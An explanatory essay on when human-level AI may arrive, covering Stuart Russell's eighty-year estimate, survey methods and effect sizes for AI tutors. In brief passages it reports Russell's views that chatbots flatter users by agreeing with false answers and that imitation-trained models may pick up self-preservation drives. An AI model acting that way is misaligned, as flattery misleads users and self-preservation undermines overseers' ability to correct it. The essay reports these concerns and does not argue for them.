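# When human-level AI will arrive, and whether capable AI teachers could come decades earlier

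## What human-level AI and competent teaching mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person can. Computer scientists have wanted to build it since the 1950s, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Teaching is one of the tasks it could do. If human-level AI is far off, could a machine still teach well much sooner?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across the board, was some eighty years away, yet he described tutoring software as already starting to work. Whether those views are consistent depends largely on what "teach" means. His later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) lists high-quality intelligent tutoring systems (software that models a subject and what the pupil knows of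 it, and chooses problems and hints accordingly) among the nearer benefits of better language understanding. A few pages later, it lists "teaching children to read" among the things everyone could have done for them once AI is fully general. These claims are consistent if a tutoring system does only part of what a teacher does.

### Three definitions of human-level AI

Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI" because it sounds less threatening, he explains in the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?*. He treats human-level AI, superintelligent AI and artificial general intelligence as other names for the same thing. He means a system that can do any task people do with their intellects, or can very quickly learn to, as well as people or better. A system that had never seen a tax return would still qualify if it could learn the work quickly. His essay also sets the standard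 by "collections of humans" rather than single people, so an AI running an airline would presumably be compared with the airline's whole staff.

Russell uses one name for human-level and superintelligent AI because he doesn't think they are successive stages. AI systems have uneven abilities. A search engine has a superb memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the opposite. By the time a system had filled in all such gaps, its speed, memory and capacity to take in information would almost certainly have made it far better than people in many fields. So he expects no single moment at which AI matches human intelligence. Because abilities are uneven, a machine could also teach well while doing much else badly.

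AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about what it calls "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) defines this as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work, such as surgery and wiring a house. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so machines could meet the definition even if nobody used them. They are also asked to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. This exception could be large for teaching. If part of what a child gets from a teacher is the attention of another person, machines could meet the definition in full and only human teachers would be able to provide that part.

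The Forecasting Research Institute runs regular surveys of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its definition of artificial general intelligence, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), sets two conditions for a commercially available system:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
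- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The 90% clause also lets a system qualify without doing a tenth of each job. That tenth may matter little in bookkeeping, but in a school it might be calming a frightened child.

### Why a stricter definition gives a later date

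Suppose definition B is stricter than definition A, so any system that meets B also meets A. Then B cannot be met before A. The chance that B has been met by any given year is at most the chance that A has, so B reaches a 50% chance in the same year as A or later.

Requiring AI to do "every" task can make the date much later, because the date then depends on the slowest task. For example, if a job has ten tasks, and machines master nine within ten years but take forty to master the tenth, they meet a standard of "at least 90% of tasks" in year ten but "every task" only in year forty, with the same pace of technological progress.

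Real definitions rarely nest this neatly. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and must cost less than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI excludes physical work and may cost several times as much as a person, but it must be for sale and outperform professionals near the top of their occupation. A machine could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the same problem with a definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to satisfy than doing remote office work, but it doesn't require pursuing goals over long periods or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

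People's answers also do not reliably follow the logic of the definitions. AI Impacts also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet respondents have put the occupations decades later in every round, and the gap in the latest one is 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference caused by the wording alone. They point to two differences that might matter. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science carries on without major disruption. The question about occupations came at the end of a series on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants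 and AI researchers, just after respondents had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured such a job, they may well have answered with a later year. So when a stricter-sounding definition gets a later date, the strictness is not always the reason.

### Median and conditional forecasts

The public usually hears a forecast of human-level AI as a single year, which is usually some kind of median. For one forecaster, the median is the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. For a group, it is often the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true, for instance that human-level AI arrives before 2100.

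A forecaster might see ten equally likely futures. In six of them, human-level AI arrives this century, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years respectively. In the other four, it does not. On the condition that it arrives this century, her median is 30 years, because half of those six futures have it by then. Without the condition, her median is 50 years, because that is when five of the ten futures have it. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but a headline that gives "30 years" and drops the condition makes her sound more confident than she is, since she sees only a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that it arrives within 30 years.

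The Forecasting Research Institute uses this two-step form, asking how likely arrival is before 2100 and, if it happens by then, in what year. The AI Impacts question about tasks is also conditional, though less visibly, because forecasters must assume that science continues undisturbed. A forecaster who expects a major war to halt research would have to set that expectation aside.

A group's forecast also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses the median instead of the average used in earlier analyses, and pools the questions about tasks and occupations. Its 50% year differs from the one most people quote,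 although the respondents and their answers are the same.

### Three senses of competent teaching

"Teaches well" is at least as ambiguous as "human-level". It can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest form of competent teaching is *raising scores in a bounded subject*, such as adding fractions or matching letters to sounds. Pupils who use the system do better on a test than similar pupils who had their usual lessons. Because the subject is limited, a designer can map it in advance. A human teacher may still run the class. The Global Learning XPRIZE, a competition that started in 2014 and is described in Russell's *Human Compatible*, set an ambitious target of this kind. It offered $15 million for software that would let children in developing countries teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months.

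*Taking a pupil through a whole course as well as a good human tutor* is much harder, because the AI has to match a good tutor rather than an ordinary lesson, and keep doing so for months. Over a year of algebra, a tutor has to notice when a pupil's trouble with equations is really trouble with negative numbers, find a second explanation when the first fails, and answer unexpected questions. Russell wrote that tutoring software took so long to improve because most of it did not understand the content it was supposed to teach and could not hold a two-way conversation with a pupil. He compared this to himself teaching string theory, which he doesn't understand, in Laotian, which he doesn't speak. Software with both defects can still drill multiplication tables, but it cannot tutor anyone through a course. A tutor also has to keep track of what the pupil knows, and Russell thought in 2019 that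 existing methods of probabilistic reasoning could already do that.

*A teacher's entire job* also includes motivation and care. A teacher gets a bored fourteen-year-old to start working, keeps thirty children safe and reasonably orderly, notices that one of them has stopped talking to her friends, and decides what to tell the parents. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell expects people to keep a real advantage in the "interpersonal professions" because they know how it feels to lose a parent or come bottom of the class. He was discussing the future of work, not schools in particular, but his last example is close to a teacher's daily work. His expectation also seems to conflict slightly with his definition of general-purpose AI as matching people at *any* intellectual task, unless knowing how failure feels is not an intellectual skill.

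These three kinds of teaching are not successive stages of a single ability. A teacher with thirty pupils rarely gives each of them what a good private tutor gives, so a machine could outdo most schoolteachers at tutoring a course and still be unable to take over a classroom. A narrow system, one that is capable in only a single field, might raise arithmetic scores without being able to do either. General-purpose AI would by definition manage the first two kinds of teaching, and also the third, except for whatever only another human being can supply. The dispute is over how much of this a machine can do before general-purpose AI exists.

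### Measuring what a pupil has learned

Researchers who test a tutor usually report an effect size. They take the difference between the average scores of two groups, one with the tutor and one without, and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores spread around their average:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average with tutor} - \text{average without tutor}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

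Suppose pupils without the tutor average 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 10. If the tutored group averages 63, the effect size is 0.3. If it averages 80, the effect size is 2.0.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 moves a median pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the untutored group. In a year of a hundred pupils, she would overtake about twelve. An effect of 2.0 would move her to about the 98th percentile, with only about two pupils still ahead of her. Many useful improvements in schooling would have effects of around 0.3.

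Because the gain in marks is divided by the standard deviation, the same gain can produce quite different effect sizes. In a selective class where the standard deviation is only 5 marks, a gain of three marks gives an effect size of 0.6, twice the figure above, though no pupil has learned any more. A test written around the exact material that pupils practised with the software also tends to give a larger effect size than a broad exam at the end of the year. The effect size always depends on what the other group was doing, too. Beating pupils who had no extra help is much easier than beating pupils who had a good human tutor for the same number of hours, and only the comparison with tutored pupils bears on whether a machine can tutor a whole course as well as a person.

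AI tutors are also hard to evaluate because they can often do the exercise for the pupil. Suppose a pupil solves four problems out of ten before using an AI tutor, nine with its help, and four once it is taken away. She has learned nothing, but a trial that measured only her score with the AI would show a large effect. An unassisted test, which pupils take without the AI, separates what they have learned from what they can do with help. For a fair comparison, pupils who never had the tutor must answer the same questions under the same conditions. A second test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasted. The measured effect can even be negative if pupils who relied on the AI practised less than the others.

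## Russell's eighty years and the case for a long wait

Russell gives his timeline of "say, eighty years," which he did not calculate, in *How Might AI Progress in the Future?* (2019), the third chapter of *Human Compatible*. He calls it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. An anecdote just before it shows where the number probably came from. A page later, he argues for a long wait by listing scientific advances that AI still needed. Several of them have since arrived or come close.

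### How a remark at Davos became eighty years

Russell told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that when the first edition of his textbook came out in 1994, he thought AI capable of posing any risk was very far away. His view shifted during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He still saw no real plan for building machines that match people in every respect, but he could imagine one taking shape.

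At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell said in answer to a question that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime, barring catastrophes. The meeting was under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to anyone present, and he had also said "Strictly off the record." Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an online article that named him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about sociopathic robots overrunning humanity within a generation.

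Russell seems to have based the eighty years on that remark. His children were quite young, and he expected medical progress to give them longer lives than most of his listeners would have. A ten-year-old in 2015 who lives to 95 would die in 2100, about eighty years after the book's publication in 2019.

Russell's 2015 remark doesn't quite match his eighty-year figure, though. If superintelligent AI will *probably* arrive within a child's lifetime, the chance of arrival by about 2100 is above 50%, and the median date must be earlier, perhaps much earlier. "My timeline of eighty years" sounds like a central estimate, but judging by the remark, 2099 is closer to the end of the period in which he expected superintelligent AI than to the middle.

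### Why Russell usually declines to give a date

Russell normally refuses to predict when human-level AI will arrive. AI pioneers have a poor record with such predictions, and he expects systems that are superhuman in one field to appear well before a general one, so there will be no single moment of arrival to date. Two observers could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether his forecast had come true.

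Progress also depends on ideas nobody has had yet. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told an interviewer in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take "five to 500 years". It is hard to be more precise about how long an idea will take to find without knowing what it is.

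Russell's other example comes from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the prospect of getting useful energy from atoms. Within hours Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom split others, which release more neutrons. Russell concludes that it would be prudent to prepare for equally sudden advances in AI. But he was fairly confident of some "breathing space", because superintelligent AI required several new ideas, whereas Szilard had needed only one.

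Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that each breakthrough takes twenty years on average and is equally likely to come at any time. A single breakthrough then has a 22% chance of arriving within five years. If AI needs four, and they are independent of one another, the chance that all four arrive within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = \left(1 - e^{-t/20}\right)^4$$

which is only about 0.2% for five years. The average wait for all four is about 42 years if researchers can work on them side by side, and eighty if each has to wait for the one before. (Russell gave no such figures; the twenty years are chosen to match his total.)

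Independence is the weak point. If one idea supplies a large part of several breakthroughs, the breathing space mostly disappears.

### Language and common sense

Russell thought human-level AI would take more than money, data and bigger computers. He wrote that a system combining all the best ideas of the world's best AI researchers in 2019 would have failed in the real world. He described four missing advances and added that there might be more to find after those, "but not very many more". Because he expected few others, his list is a fair test of his timeline.

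Russell began with language, because a machine that understands it can take in what people already know instead of rediscovering everything from raw sensory data. But reading requires knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had tried to get around this with NELL, a program that read English web pages from 2010 to 2018 and collected over 120 million "beliefs". It rated only 3% of them as reliable, and people regularly had to weed out errors, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Each error made the next page harder to read correctly. Russell's example of a task well beyond the technology of 2019 was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and work out how the impeachment process against Richard Nixon would probably end.

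In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York, he did predict that researchers would work out language during the 2020s, though not perfectly. He was right, but his book had recommended starting the machine off with hand-coded knowledge and improving the way it represented facts. Companies instead trained very large networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the networks picked up a great deal of common sense. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster in November 2026, Russell points out that the 2020 edition of his textbook already explained how to build and train such networks, with samples from OpenAI's GPT-2. Nobody at the time expected the paragraphs GPT-2 produced to be true.

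By late 2026 the Nixon task looks achievable. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) reports that a historian using OpenAI's Astra model that November took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The remaining problem with language is mostly truthfulness. Russell told ERR that developers train chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots give people the answers they expect, even false ones. NELL made errors because it lacked knowledge, but a chatbot may agree with a user's mistake even when it can answer the same question correctly for someone else.

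### Learning concepts that build on one another

In September 2015 physicists at the LIGO observatories detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged over a billion years earlier. They recognised the signal because Einstein's theory predicted its shape, and Einstein had built on centuries of earlier physics. Russell argued that no network, however large, could get from raw sensory data to that detection in a single step, and that a machine would have to accumulate concepts as scientists did.

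This requires a sense of what is relevant and the ability to invent new concepts. The day of the week helps predict traffic on a bridge but not gravitational waves, and in 2019 human engineers usually made such choices for the machine. A program that watches people play backgammon can explain their moves more simply once it has defined "doubles". Programs could already invent concepts in simple cases like this, but a real scientific theory involved far too many possible concepts for them to try.

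The best evidence on this now comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original fifty problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

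In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude produced a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats it as proved in *AI #196* and adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Also in November, Russell said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the professors.

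These results are strong evidence that machines can extend a body of theory, but weaker evidence that they can invent important new concepts. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and a system may reach it with definitions that mathematicians already use. The manuscripts could contain ideas that others will build on, but people will need time to find out. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, expects mathematicians to be poring over them for a while. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

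Machines also remain poor at learning on the job. Russell wanted them to match both the cumulative learning of scientists and that of ordinary people over their lives. A new employee is much more useful after six months because she has learned how the office works. Today's models do not automatically update when given new information. In April 2026, Hassabis named this as an unsolved problem, along with memory over long tasks and basic lapses of logic, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Users can work around the lack of updating by giving the model written notes, which probably works better for a week-long project than a year-long one.

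Models also need far more examples than people do. In 2020 Russell pointed out that a child learns what a giraffe is from one picture, not two million. He made the same point in a February 2026 podcast, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), where he said that AI might need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. This is a fair description of how companies train models, but a trained model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions.

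### Discovering actions and managing thought

Russell considered the discovery of high-level actions the most important step towards human-level AI. He estimated that a PhD takes about a trillion elementary actions, down to the movements of single fingers. People plan in larger units, such as applying for a visa, and each unit contains smaller ones. In 2019 programs could plan well with such a hierarchy if somebody gave them one, but they could not construct one themselves. Engineers could train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but only because they already knew what standing up was. Russell wanted a robot that would discover for itself that standing up is useful. He thought this advance could come at any moment, perhaps by combining existing ideas in the right way.

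Language models avoided much of the problem. People pass on their library of actions in language, as Russell noted, so a model trained on that language learns it. The model doesn't have to discover that a trip abroad involves tickets and a passport, because thousands of people have written about both. By autumn 2026, Karpathy was writing that advanced AI could finish in weeks work that had taken highly experienced professionals years.

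ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing discovery. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system must find out by trial what its actions do and what counts as success. People can solve all the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the foundation, reports two scores from September, each with a different harness, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so this is the score to compare with other models' results. It scored 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, meaning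 the information it has in view as it works.

The gap of 37 points bears on the last advance on Russell's list, the management of mental activity, which means choosing what to think about next. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose efficiently, but it had only one kind of thought. It looked one move further along some line of play, millions or billions of times per move. Russell guessed that Lee used only a few thousand thoughts of many kinds, such as dividing the board into separate fights or ruling out a whole class of moves. Nobody knew how to organise such a mixture in a machine.

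Reasoning models, which work on a problem at length before answering, are a partial solution. Russell compares them to a chess player who makes an easy move at once and stops to think about a hard one. He told Handelsblatt that they were closer to human-level AI than plain language models but probably still not enough. Astra's scores fit this view fairly well, since the model did much better when other software, called a harness, helped manage its context. How much that matters depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system, and an employer would probably say it does. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

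Researchers have therefore made substantial progress on all four advances in seven years. The breakthroughs were not independent, because they came largely from training very large networks on human text and then training them further to reason and use tools. Russell may still be right that more breakthroughs are missing, but his 2019 list no longer supports a wait of anything like eighty years.

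### Whether Russell has revised the figure

In 2020 Russell told the Carnegie Council that he had "no doubt" current technology would stop short of human intelligence unless researchers solved the major open problems, and he listed much the same problems as in his book. Two years later, in a World Economic Forum interview, he put the experts' median for general-purpose AI at around 2045 and called himself "a little more on the conservative side". If his own estimate was still 2099, it was 54 years later than the median, which is more than "a little". He may have been speaking loosely, or he may already have moved his estimate earlier.

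In March 2023 Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter shows greater urgency but contains no forecast. The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview with him, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), has 2030 in its title as a possible "point of no return", but that date is the programme's billing and shouldn't be read as Russell's prediction.

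He came closest to a new forecast in January 2026, when he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25% chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before the AI investment bubble bursts. If they did arrive, he said, the world would have AGI systems more powerful than people and no way to control them. Otherwise, companies would fail to earn back their investments.

A 25% chance of AGI within a few years is barely compatible with a median of 2099. Suppose the bubble lasts five years. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough then stayed the same, the total chance would reach 50% after about twelve years, in 2038. To keep the median at 2099, the yearly chance would have to drop to about a tenth of its present level when the bubble burst, and stay there for nearly seventy years. A crash could slow research, but Russell himself recalls that researchers kept working on neural networks in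 the 1980s, when expert systems dominated the field, and that today's language models exist because they did.

Some of his later remarks suggest a long wait, while others suggest a shorter one. In the February podcast, he still said AGI was several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments. In September, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said AI could definitely become an existential threat within years if people made mistakes in developing and governing it. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said the heads of AI companies expected AGI between 2027 and 2030. He added that they saw more of the latest models than he did and that, as an outsider, he didn't know where the leading edge was.

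Russell does not seem to have replaced the eighty years with another number. But he has given a one-in-four chance of AGI before a bubble bursts, so he no longer holds the view that people usually take from his book, and quoting eighty years as his current forecast would be misleading.

### Arguments for a long wait in late 2026

Russell's main technical argument is now that companies are training the wrong kind of thing. A neural network is essentially a circuit, and training adjusts the strength of its connections. A program is far more expressive. A few lines of code can add two numbers of any length, while a fixed circuit needs more parts for every extra digit. Researchers train circuits because a small change to a program usually breaks it, which makes programs hard to improve gradually. Russell thinks older, program-like approaches may yet turn out to be the right direction. His objection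 is weaker against current systems than against a bare network, because a reasoning model can take as many steps as it needs, and it can write and run a program to add two long numbers.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks the field has chosen the wrong method. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that text leaves out most of what a small child knows about the physical world, and that machines will have to learn it from richer data such as video. Success in mathematics does little to answer this argument, because mathematics is mostly text. The argument matters a lot if human-level AI has to wire houses and perform surgery, as AI Impacts' definition requires, and much less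 if the standard is office work. It also doesn't give a date, since human-level AI might follow quickly if LeCun's preferred method succeeded next year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported on 7 September in *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. ARC-AGI-3 should be hard for such systems because its environments are new to them. A score of 62.7% counts against the strongest version of his claim, although people can solve every environment.

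The argument from reliability seems stronger. Russell explained it in 2020 with taxi drivers. A driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel, and a good one has no serious accident in that time. That is a reliability of at least 99.999999% per second, or "eight nines". A car with six nines would have a serious accident about once a month. Engineers first demonstrated a self-driving car on a freeway in 1987, but driverless taxis didn't become an ordinary sight in San Francisco until the 2020s. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving team, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.

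This would also explain why AI progressed so quickly in mathematics. A system can fail at a proof a hundred times and keep the one attempt that Lean accepts, whereas a customer-service agent has to be right the first time. Russell cites the payments company Klarna, which by his account dismissed its customer-service staff in favour of AI and hired people again six months later. Progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer may therefore be a poor guide to progress in jobs where every mistake reaches a person.

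Karpathy's "decade" needs some caution, however. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit from AI, while a small group was experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". That phrase suggests faster progress than slow, steady work on reliability would bring. Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

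Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers a newer argument for a longer wait. He largely agrees with a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic, but points out that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. A system that is superhuman at AI research might still lack data from other fields, and it can't obtain that data just by thinking faster. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. His argument could justify expecting years of extra delay, but the bottleneck would have to be very severe to justify seventy years.

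Hassabis accepts that learning on the job, memory and consistent reasoning are unsolved, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. People who agree about which abilities are missing can still disagree by decades about how long they will take to develop.

### Whether eighty years ahead is too early to work on safety

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed Russell's book in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson writes that Russell wants an enormous change, though he seems at first to want only a few people to look into the problem. AI researchers would have to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and build machines that try to learn what people want. Hanson thinks that nobody can plan such a change eighty years ahead, because nobody knows how future AI systems will be organised. They might consist of many small services,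 none of them with much scope to do harm. Engineers have nearly always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures. He compares worrying now to hearing in 1500 that nuclear weapons might be possible, when the sensible response would have been to build up general resources and wait.

Russell had already replied to a similar objection in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The right time to begin depends on when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If the problem is eighty years away, people can wait seventy years for a solution that takes ten, but they are already late if it might take a century. Nobody can say in advance how long the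 solution will take.

Hanson knew the asteroid argument and thought the comparison unfair, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass. Russell's warning, as Hanson puts it, is that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way, and that people will know a lot more a decade beforehand. They therefore disagree about whether early work achieves anything. A physicist in 1500 could have spent his whole life on nuclear safety without making the world any safer.

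Events have given Hanson some support. Russell wrote his book about machines that pursue objectives their designers specify. He said in November 2026 that the field switched around 2020 to systems that imitate people, and he now worries that they acquire human drives such as self-preservation from the data. He hadn't planned for that design. Still, some of the early work carries over. The central idea of his book is a system that is never quite certain of its objective, and he told ERR that such a system would have less reason to flatter its users.

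Hanson's advice to wait also depended on having plenty of time. If the company heads are right that human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2030, the decade of clearer warning he described began between 2017 and 2020 and was already under way when he published his review.

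## What surveys of AI researchers say, and how past forecasts fared

Russell called his eighty-year estimate conservative because surveys suggested that most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. He was probably thinking mainly of the largest survey available to him, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

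In an older survey, run in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a lower bar, asking when a machine could carry out *most* human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. Their sample was also unusual, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that group was the most likely to reply. In Walsh's own larger survey, the median was about 2061 among AI experts, the same as in Grace's, and about 2039 among non-experts.

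So "around the middle of the century" is a fair summary of dates that ran from 2040 to 2061. Most answers to a 2016 poll could also fit that summary, although they seem more pessimistic. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds thought it was more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never come. "More than 25 years" meant any time after 2041, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2300.

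### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times. It emails everyone who recently published in certain conferences and journals, whose number grew from two in 2016 to six in the latest round. AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey taken | Answers | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
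|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey, presumably because of rounding. It also reports that the expected wait for "every task" shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, so the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

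AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points (say, a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100). This smooth curve always starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%, so the method has no good way to represent someone who thinks human-level AI may never arrive.

If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that respondent $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$, and there are $n$ respondents, the averaged curve is

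$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the published date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. Five people might give chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 95% and 95% for arrival by a certain year. Their average is 50%, so that year becomes the group's date, although three of the five think arrival by then is unlikely. A confident minority can therefore pull the date a long way forward, or back.

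A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the group was. Grace and colleagues report that, although this group was comparatively cautious, its averaged curve in 2023 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, about four years later, and a 50% chance by 2047.

The falling response rate is a bigger worry than the averaging. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and received 2,052 replies, some of which it removed because it had invited the wrong people. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online post about the 2023 round, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk had never opened the email and would have answered differently. The commenter acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps against this bias and found no sign of it at the level of individual questions.

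There is good evidence that forecasts depend on who is surveyed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, and with less uncertainty. People who think a goal is close are presumably more likely to go to a conference about it. AI Impacts' sample may instead be skewed toward later dates. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts cautions that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supply the mailing list. These researchers have seen unreleased models, but they may also have a financial interest in believing that human-level AI is near.

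### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions in the table, so the forecasts of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation come from different people. Two large random groups drawn from the same researchers should hold much the same views on average, so nearly all of the gap must come from the questions.

That makes it hard to say when AI researchers expect human-level AI. The headline date is the one for tasks. In a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski merged both groups' answers to the 2023 survey and got a median of 2073, 26 years later than the headline date. Neither date is obviously right. The merged date gives weight to both wordings but mixes two questions that respondents may have understood quite differently.

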